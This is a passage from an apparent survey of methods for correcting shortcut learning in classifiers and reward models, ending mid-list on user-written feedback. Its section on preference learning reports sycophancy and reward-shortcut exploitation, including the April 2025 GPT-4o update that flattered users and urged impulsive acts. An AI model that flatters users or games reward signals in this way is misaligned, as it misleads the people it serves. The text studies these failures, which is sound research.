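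So people care whether a model is accurate for the right reasons, at least when they know what those reasons are. Participants in the survey couldn't correct explanations, so it can't show that correcting a model restores trust. A teacher who believed the wrong rule might well have trusted the third system most.

### What later comparisons found

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six XIL methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, using stored masks in place of a teacher. Five of their results appear below, with test accuracy on decoy digits, decoy fashion pictures and photographs of skin lesions. The known shortcut in the skin photographs is a coloured patch beside some of the lesions.

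| Method | Digits | Fashion | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Reward for highlighting the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The original penalty and counterexamples both brought the networks close to their scores on images without decoys (98.8% and 89.1%). Rewarding the right region failed on the fashion images, perhaps because a model can use that region and the decoy together. No method improved accuracy on the skin photographs.

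Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the marked region an explanation highlighted. On the digits, the input-gradient penalty cut this from 23.1% to zero, as measured with input gradients. LIME, which the penalty does not use, still highlighted 32.1% of the region, down from 59.8%. On the skin photographs, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced Grad-CAM's figure from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy stayed the same. They count this as an improvement in the model's explanations, though it may not have improved anything else.

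In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) give one reason a penalty can improve explanations more than behaviour. The penalty measures gradients only at the training points, so a model can have a gradient of zero at every one of them and still change its answer between them. Making the model very smooth prevents this, but may also cause it to make poor use of the core feature.

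They compared the penalty with methods that change the masked region during training. One adds random noise to it, much as CAIPI can. Another searches for the change that most increases the model's error. These are accuracies in the worst group, which for digits and leaves means the worst class:

| Method | Decoy digits | Sugar beet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
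| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst-case changes and penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The sugar beet images come from Schramowski and colleagues, again with the background replaced. The digits were harder than the earlier ones because the decoy filled half of each image.

Randomly changing the irrelevant region works less well when the region contains many features. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has one slightly noisy core feature and D irrelevant features, each equal to the correct answer in training. After training with random changes, the irrelevant features together receive D/(D + K) of the weight, where K is larger when the core feature is less noisy. With K = 10, ten irrelevant features receive half the weight and 990 receive 99%. A large background has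 many thousands of pixels, so random noise may leave much of the shortcut in place. Adding the penalty helped greatly on the digits.

Changing the data also worked better in the newest comparison. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed clothing pictures on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a matching background or a colour cast over the whole image. Training on additional images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy without the shortcut by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Methods that act on the explanation raised it by at most 1.6 points, though they moved up to 14 points more of the heatmap onto the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength using test images with the shortcut randomised. Real teachers rarely have such images, so all of these gains may be overestimates.

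A cleaner heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a correction worked. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) instead checks whether models that learned from explanations do well on additional datasets.

### Choosing between a penalty and counterexamples

The penalty requires access to the model's gradients and control over its loss function, which rules out decision trees and models available only through a company's service. Counterexamples work with any model that can be retrained on new data. Either method can repair a model that has already learned a shortcut. When Friedrich and colleagues switched on the corrections after 50 rounds of ordinary training, the models recovered under both methods.

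If an expert has to draw every mask, the penalty usually takes less work than counterexamples. In the same study, the input-gradient penalty overcame the decoys with a few dozen masks, while counterexamples needed considerably more. The difference matters less if the shortcut always appears in the same place or is easy to recognise, because software can then draw the masks.

Counterexamples also require a sensible replacement for the marked part. Random grey is fine for the corner of a digit image, but an X-ray with noise in place of part of a lung doesn't look like a real X-ray. A penalty avoids this problem, but its strength is hard to set without data that is free of the shortcut. A developer can use both, as Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) did in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*.

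Neither method suits a shortcut that a user can't mark separately from the object. If the birdwatcher photographs water birds from further away, her model may learn that birds that look small are water birds, and the only region she could mark is the bird itself. A colour cast also covers both the bird and the background. In the experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, training on the clothing alone helped less against colour casts than against patches, because the casts coloured the clothing too.

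A shortcut can also be the absence of something. About half of the non-cancerous skin images that Heo and colleagues used contain a coloured patch, so a model can learn to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Their ordinary network correctly classified 96.5% of non-cancerous images with a patch but only 55.9% of those without one, where a teacher has no patch to mask. Masking the patches in the other images and training with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancerous images fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. For shortcuts like these, the teacher has to correct a concept, such as size or the presence of a patch, instead of a set of pixels.

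## Correcting with altered examples, concepts and sentences

The birdwatcher can't mark "size" on a photograph, but she could look at an enlarged version of the same bird and confirm that the label still applies. Teachers can also rewrite examples by hand, tell a model which concepts to ignore, switch off learned features, or describe the model's failures in a sentence.

### Images that flip the prediction

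In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), software alters images and a teacher judges the results. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. An image generator changes a training image, as little as possible, until the classifier changes its answer.
2. The teacher compares the two images and decides whether the core feature has changed.
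3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. If it has, the classifier was right to change its answer.
4. The software retrains the classifier, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the generator gets the birdwatcher's model to switch from "water bird" to "land bird" by replacing a pond with grass. The altered image still shows a duck, so she keeps the "water bird" label and adds the image to her training set. With CAIPI, she would have had to mark the pond herself. Here the generator looks for changes that alter the model's prediction, so she doesn't need to suspect the pond in advance. It can also change an object's size or remove a feature, which a heatmap can't show.

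The method creates its own exceptions to the spurious association, so it can work when the training data contain none. Bender and colleagues found that it still helped on two datasets when the spurious feature matched the label in every training image. The teacher's judgement of the new images provides the information needed to tell the spurious feature from the relevant one.

They tested CFKD on five datasets:

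- **Squares.** The label is the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the spurious feature.
- **Smiling.** These are celebrity portraits with a copyright tag added, more visibly on one class than the other.
- **Blond hair.** These are also celebrity portraits, with gender as the spurious feature.
- **Camelyon17.** The task is to find cancer cells in tissue slides, which look different depending on the hospital they came from.
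- **Follicles.** The task is to tell "primordial" from "growing" follicles in the ovaries of rats. The difference lies in the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger.

A model that used only size would classify 1,235 of the 1,507 follicle images (82%) correctly, but it would misclassify every small growing follicle and every large primordial one. Bender and colleagues therefore report average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups, on which the same model would score 50%.

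| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

RR-ClArC penalises a network's internal sensitivity to a known spurious feature. Bender and colleagues say the comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage, because the competing methods received perfect group labels. But in most runs CFKD also had privileged help from its teacher, an "oracle", which was a second network that had learned the task from data without the spurious association. The table therefore shows how well CFKD can perform with a simulated teacher that has already learned the right rule.

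They compared types of teacher only on the squares, with a weaker spurious association and a single round of correction. The model improved most with the oracle, but it also improved with a person using a simple accept-or-reject screen and with a program that checked whether the changes fell on the core feature. With random answers, its accuracy fell to chance, so the extra images alone did not produce the gains.

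Judging whether an artificial follicle has gained a layer of cells takes an expert, unlike judging the brightness of a square. A pathologist who approved the old label by mistake would be making a false accept, and the experiments don't show how often this would happen.

The teacher also depends on the generator. With three other generators, accuracy on Camelyon17 never rose above the uncorrected 55.3%. Some tended to change small areas of the image or failed to flip the prediction, and the teacher can only reject alterations that the generator shows her. The gains on Camelyon17 were also smaller for a large pretrained pathology model, whose accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.6% when the researchers retrained the whole network.

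### Editing text by hand

People can make altered examples themselves, which is easier with text than with photographs. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired crowdworkers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. The workers had to produce a review that made sense and change nothing unnecessary. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

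This counterfactually augmented data removes associations that nobody has pointed out. Suppose eight of ten horror-film reviews are negative. A model could learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. Editors reverse the opinion in each review but leave "horror" in place, so the combined set has ten negative horror reviews and ten positive ones, and the word no longer predicts whether a review is positive or negative. Kaushik and colleagues found that "horror" and "romantic" lost their influence in a simple linear model.

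They tested a small recurrent network (a Bi-LSTM) and BERT on original reviews and on revised ones:

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and their revisions | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the revised training reviews, which inflates the scores in the last row. The editing left detectable traces, since BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. Text from other sources is a fairer test. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% when trained with the revisions and 80.0% when trained with the same number of ordinary reviews. Training with the revisions also gave better results on Yelp reviews and tweets.

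The method is expensive. A revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778. Editors also disagreed about what to change. When two people revised the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only about 25% on average.

### When the edits are too narrow

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why such edits can also do harm. For example, "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" implies "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor who changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it contradict the first. Every other word appears under both labels, so a model that learned from only these two examples would use only the verb. It would then miss the contradiction if the editor instead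 changed "two" to "three".

The number of children is a core feature, but the editor left it alone, so training treats it like a spurious feature. Joshi and He show this with a linear model in which each feature tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other. An edit reverses the label and some of the features. An unedited feature then fits the original label but not the revised one. Over the combined data these cancel, so the feature gets a weight of zero, whether it is spurious or core.

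So incomplete editing removes the spurious features along with some of the core ones, and the net effect depends on how much the editors covered. Let *a* be the edited features' share of the total core signal, measured by squared averages. Under the paper's assumptions, the model's squared distance from an ideal model works out as

error with incomplete edits = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)), error with no edits = 1/6

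If the edits cover a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 without edits. If they cover 90%, it is 0.03. By these formulas, editing lowers the error only when the edits cover more than 50% of the signal, although Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77%.

They then checked the effect on real edits, sorted by type. Each model in this table learned from 1,400 sentence pairs, and each column tests it on one kind of edit:

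| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on either kind of edit helped with edits of the same kind and hurt with the other three kinds. The pattern was weaker for yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on replaced words also helped with changed quantities. With the number of examples fixed, training on a mix of more types of edit improved accuracy on sentence pairs from other sources.

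Adding more edits of the same kind does not solve the problem. On sentence pairs, edited data worked better than ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. In a separate comparison, BERT did about equally well with edited pairs (60.2%) and ordinary pairs (59.7%), but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, did worse with edited pairs (70.0%) than with ordinary ones (73.8%). *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had also found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

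The editors also strengthened the association between negation words and contradiction. Many inserted "not" as an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, so negation words predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the original. On pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% with the edited data and 63.3% without it. The model learned this shortcut from the editors' habits, much as the birdwatcher's model learned to rely on ponds from the habits of photographers.

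Kaushik's better results on reviews may reflect the task, since reversing an opinion usually requires changing most of the words that express it. One response is to make larger edits by machine. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews, which worked better than the human edits in some settings.

### Rules about concepts

A teacher who knows the general rule shouldn't need to demonstrate it one example at a time. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduces CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of pictures of simple solid objects. A picture belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training pictures that cube is always grey. Marking regions is not enough here, because the core feature (being a cube) and the spurious one (being grey) occupy the same pixels.

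An ordinary image network scored 99.6% on validation pictures with the same flaw and 70.3% on test pictures with cubes of any colour. The researchers then corrected its heatmaps with perfect outlines of the relevant objects. The heatmaps improved, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. The network was looking at the right object for the wrong reason. (On a larger version with seven classes, the same correction did help, from 84.5% to 89.3%.)

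Their alternative splits the model in two. The first part turns the picture into a table of each object's size, shape, colour, material and position, and the second predicts the class from that table. An explanation shows which entries the prediction relied on, so a teacher can reject "grey" and keep "cube". Training then penalises reliance on rejected entries, as the right-reasons loss penalises reliance on rejected pixels. When the researchers supplied the correct rule for every class, test accuracy rose from 81.7% to 91.3%.

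They also tried a single rule for all pictures, never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Average accuracy on the other two classes must therefore have fallen from about 96% to 83%, though the size of the drop is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. A teacher who checked only the class she had corrected would have missed the drop.

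The rules in these experiments came from the dataset's definitions, not from people. The first part of the model had also learned from pictures with every object's properties labelled. Someone has to supply this vocabulary of properties before a teacher can use it. For example, a teacher can't apply a rule about webbed feet if the table has no column for feet.

### Switching off what a model has learned

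*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people disable features that a text classifier has learned. The networks in the paper each had 30 internal features. For each feature, the software shows a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most, and people say which class, if any, the phrases suggest. If their answer doesn't match how the network uses the feature, the software sets the feature's connections to the output to zero and retrains the remaining connections.

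In one test, networks classified discussions as being about Christianity or atheism, and ten crowdworkers voted on each word cloud. Many features for atheism responded to the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Gregg. The votes switched off an average of 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the original discussions but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious websites, where those names were irrelevant. Because the word clouds covered every feature, nobody had to suspect the names beforehand.

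Another test used short biographies of surgeons and nurses, in which gender was a shortcut. After the votes switched off about 11 features, the gap between men and women fell from 0.250 to 0.163 in one type of error and from 0.338 to 0.149 in the other.

The same procedure backfired on a dataset of abusive messages, where gender bias increased after the workers' votes switched off 12 features. The workers had been told not to treat gender words as evidence, but many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and also mention women. The workers reasonably judged these phrases abusive and kept the features. One annotator then applied a stricter rule and switched off every feature that involved gender words, 18 on average. This lowered most measures of bias, but the F1 score fell by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on a second one.

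Turning a feature entirely on or off doesn't suit one that mixes useful and harmful patterns. The work also grows with the size of the model. BERT has 768 features at the equivalent point, so ten votes on each would require 7,680 judgements.

### A sentence about the failures

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) requires much less input from the user. The tool shows pictures from one class, with those the model got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

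Suppose the birdwatcher sees that her model misses water birds on lawns, and types "grass". The software uses CLIP to score how well each water-bird photograph matches that word. A threshold splits the photographs into those with grass and those without. She can check the split on the screen and try another word if it looks wrong. The software then retrains the model's last layer to minimise

max(average loss with grass, average loss without grass)

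The model can no longer do well by classifying only the ducks on ponds correctly. Group DRO uses the same idea, but with thousands of group labels instead of a word.

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people without expertise, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets. Worst-group accuracy comes first in each cell, followed by average accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds | Blond hair |
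|---|---|---|
| Best version of ordinary training | 63.4% / 96.0% | 65.8% / 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean over participants | 69.8% / 84.1% | 83.7% / 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% / 90.7% | 88.8% / 92.9% |
| Group DRO with full group labels | 81.3% / 88.1% | 89.2% / 91.8% |

These figures use each participant's best phrase, chosen by worst-group accuracy. A real user wouldn't know that number, so the middle rows are optimistic. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose but average accuracy fell by 12 points.

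Many participants found the known shortcuts, typing "forest" for the birds and "men" for the portraits. Others entered "birds", "beak" or "a bird with no head". Several wrote "darker blond hair", which describes a real weakness of the model but concerns the core feature. Lee and colleagues report that some people gave overly general descriptions, named the class instead of the problem, or noticed only large objects.

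On ImageNet, the researchers did the teaching themselves and found 31 kinds of picture on which a standard model did badly. For example, it recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these difficult pictures from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. The researchers used ImageNet's validation pictures both to develop the descriptions and to measure accuracy, so part of the gain may come from selecting cases that the first model happened to get wrong.

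Clarify depends on the user seeing the model's failures. If all the birdwatcher's water birds are on water, the "wrong" side of the screen won't show her any errors caused by backgrounds, and there will be no ducks on grass to give more weight to. Clarify also depends on CLIP, which performs poorly on specialised subjects such as medical scans.

An apparent model failure may instead be a labeling mistake or an ambiguous case. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes an audit of 100 image questions that a vision-language model had supposedly answered wrongly. Only 45 were clear errors by the model. In 37 cases the stored answer contradicted the image, and the other 18 were ambiguous. A teacher who explained all 100 as model failures would often be explaining mistakes in the labels.

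Software can also propose the descriptions. *LADDER* (2024) has a language model suggest attributes that a classifier may depend on, then checks whether errors are more common when those attributes are absent. Lee and colleagues tried an earlier automatic tool on several ImageNet classes. Its keywords were often just close to the class name, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep, and retraining with them lowered accuracy on the difficult pictures from 45.2% to 44.3%.

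### From concepts to weights

A newer method, CBDebug, combines feedback on concepts with reweighting. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) applies it to models that first score an image for readable concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predict the class from those scores. The user ticks the concepts that the model shouldn't use.

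Deleting the ticked concepts isn't enough, because the remaining ones may carry the same information. CBDebug therefore uses the deleted concepts' scores to find the examples that break the association. It shuffles the labels, which destroys any link between label and concept, and trains a small classifier to tell shuffled data from real data. An example that this classifier gives a probability η of being shuffled gets a weight of η/(1 − η). With a perfect classifier and a single concept for water or land, a Waterbirds photograph of a water bird on land would get a weight of about 14.7, and one on water about 0.27. CBDebug also pastes or blends unwanted concepts into low-weight images without changing their labels, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a water bird on water.

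Six people each ticked concepts for two types of model. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Method | Concepts are image patches | Concepts are words |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Delete the ticked concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Delete them and retrain normally | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Deletion alone roughly halved the score of the word-based model, which had only 10 to 30 concepts and therefore few left to predict from. During normal retraining, the model learned new words from the same biased photographs to replace those the user had removed: "water" for "beach", "harbor" and "lake", and "bamboo" for "forest".

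The results for the word-based model varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points for CBDebug. When a language model ticked the concepts instead of a person, the score was 58.3%, so human judgement may not be essential for a shortcut this familiar. Enouen and Galhotra warn that inaccurate feedback can undo the benefit. Their method also treats a concept as good or bad for all classes, so a user can't mark water as irrelevant to ducks but relevant to another class.

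### Effort, expressiveness and typical mistakes

| Correction | Effort | What it can express | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging altered images | One decision per image, possibly thousands | Any change that the generator can make, including size and absence | Keeping the old label after the core feature has changed |
| Rewriting text | About five minutes per review | Anything the editor can put into words | Always changing the same kind of feature |
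| Stating a rule about concepts | One rule, once a vocabulary exists | Properties that share the same pixels | Applying a rule to classes it doesn't suit |
| Switching off features | One judgement per feature, from several people | Whatever the model has already learned | Keeping a feature that mixes good and bad evidence |
| Describing failures | A few minutes per dataset | Visible patterns with a short name | Naming the class, or a pattern that isn't the cause |

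The corrections that take the least effort also have the broadest effects. If the birdwatcher misjudges one altered photograph, she adds one bad example to her training set, but if she types the wrong word into Clarify, the software reweights a whole class. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) also extends single corrections. When a user relabels a blue wall that the model had taken for sky, the software finds regions with similar colours and textures in other images and relabels those too. The paper reports that this cuts annotation work to between a quarter and a third of what it would otherwise be. But the search relies on the same surface cues that caused the model's mistake, so a correct label for one blue wall could spread to a patch of real sky.

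But broad corrections are easier to inspect. The birdwatcher can read a one-word correction, look at the photographs it selects and withdraw it. A habit spread over thousands of edits, like the crowdworkers' use of "not", is much harder to notice, because each edit is correct on its own.

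## Preference and user feedback for language models

Questions to a chatbot rarely have a single right answer, so a teacher can't label answers the way the birdwatcher labels photographs. Instead, a human rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters tend to pick longer answers, or answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn length or agreement as a shortcut, and the language model will learn to exploit it.

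### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. For a question x and two answers, A and B, it gives the probability that a rater picks A as

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score, or reward. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

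Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 60% of the time. The lead d that fits these choices best satisfies σ(d) = 0.6, so

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Collecting more comparisons from the same raters doesn't reduce the longer answer's lead, because being chosen 6,000 times out of 10,000 gives it the same lead as 60 out of 100. That lead can also outweigh a difference in accuracy. If raters would choose a slightly more accurate answer over an equally long one 55% of the time, the extra accuracy adds ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, to its score. If the two effects simply add, a longer but less accurate answer scores about 0.20 more than a shorter, more accurate one.

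### How training magnifies a small preference

Training then adjusts the language model to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have shifted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on the ideal solution, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

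If the original model wrote long and short answers equally often, and only length affects the score, the odds of a long answer become 1.5^(1/β):

| Penalty strength β | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, the language model develops a much stronger habit than the raters had. Best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, has the same effect without further training. If half of the model's answers are short and long answers always score higher, a short answer is kept from eight draws only when all eight are short, or once in 256 times.

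Suppose longer answers win 60 comparisons and shorter answers win 40. Adding 20 equally good pairs in which the shorter answer won balances the counts, so the log-odds in favour of longer answers fall to ln(60/60), or 0. Adding 60 such pairs instead gives ln(60/100), or −0.51, and the reward model favours short answers. Using only pairs of equal length isn't a safe alternative, because they contain no information about whether length should count. Someone has to decide which answers are equally good, and any mistakes they make will affect the reward model's scores.

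### Balancing the data with rewritten answers

Real data contains imbalances like this. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

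Those answers differed in other ways too, so the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. They compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The two disagreed in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. On average, the five features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models were rewarding features that people slightly disliked. Structure was an exception, since people's preference for it was about as strong as the models'.

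To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, added it to the losing answer and retrained. Overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection. In every new pair, the feature appears only in the losing answer, much like the 60 extra wins for short answers. The reward models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the correction widened that gap. Whether this counts as damage depends on whether a reward model should copy people's taste for flattery, which we can't determine by measuring its agreement with raters.

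### Correcting several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut may lead the language model to another. If length stops earning reward, the model can write more lists instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, which describes fixes for single biases that "redirect optimization pressure".

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore target several shortcuts together. Their method, PRISM, measures each answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary with simple rules. It also uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to score features including sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. If A is the answer that raters chose, training minimises

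loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − λ₁K) + λ₂R

- **K measures similarity.** It is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting it means that the reward model needs a larger lead when the answers are alike in length and tone, so it has to find the difference elsewhere.
- **R measures correlation.** It adds up the squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut feature across a batch of answers. A correlation of 0.5 with length adds 0.25, while a correlation of 0.1 adds only 0.01.

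They trained a model with eight billion parameters on eight public preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, where a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher:

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| PRISM | 98.7% | 68.3% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 87.8% |

The paper lists the ordinary model's average as 83.6%, but its four category scores average 84.7%, so the gain is about three points. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, PRISM had the highest average of the models compared, at 71.0% to the runner-up's 70.1%. But on the hardest level it scored 46.9%, while guessing would give 50% and another model scored 53.0%. A score below chance suggests that PRISM was still rewarding some feature of the worse answers.

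PRISM's reward had close to zero correlation with length, tone and sycophancy. This is weaker evidence of success than the benchmark scores, because the training directly penalises such correlations. Zero isn't clearly the right target, since a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. PRISM also treats helpfulness as a shortcut, which is odder still because a reward model is supposed to reward helpfulness.

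In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular order. A simple correction to the finished reward model reduced some biases, but others persisted.

### Agreement as a shortcut

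Agreeing with the user makes an answer better only when the user is right. A chatbot should agree with the birdwatcher if she says that herons aren't ducks, but correct her if she says that coots are. A reward model that has learned that agreement is good will favor agreement in the second case too, even though she is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues showed that, if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of picking an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. The reward can therefore favour a different kind of answer from the one raters usually pick. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the correction is excellent. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09 and the reward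 slightly favours correction.

One experiment measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, it compared 64 generated answers that agreed with the user against 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

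Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was. If every agreeing answer had a lead of 0.41, for example, the penalty would be 0.41. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it in training. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know when the user is wrong, information the reward model lacked.

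Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because a user who holds a false belief may prefer to hear it confirmed. They did not test this either, but a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons do collect ratings from the person who asked.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, a chatbot with 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

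OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reporting that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

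This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they were likely to reward the same agreeable behaviour that the new signal had encouraged. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

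OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user trials look good.

### Corrections that users write

A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy, but a comment such as "you mixed up cause and effect" also identifies a fault that someone can check. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much such comments help by planting faults in good answers.

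They started with strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. For each answer, a language model made four faulty versions:

- One swapped a cause and its effect.
- One left out an essential detail. For example, a database command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete all accounts.
- One replaced a name, number or piece of software with a plausible wrong one.
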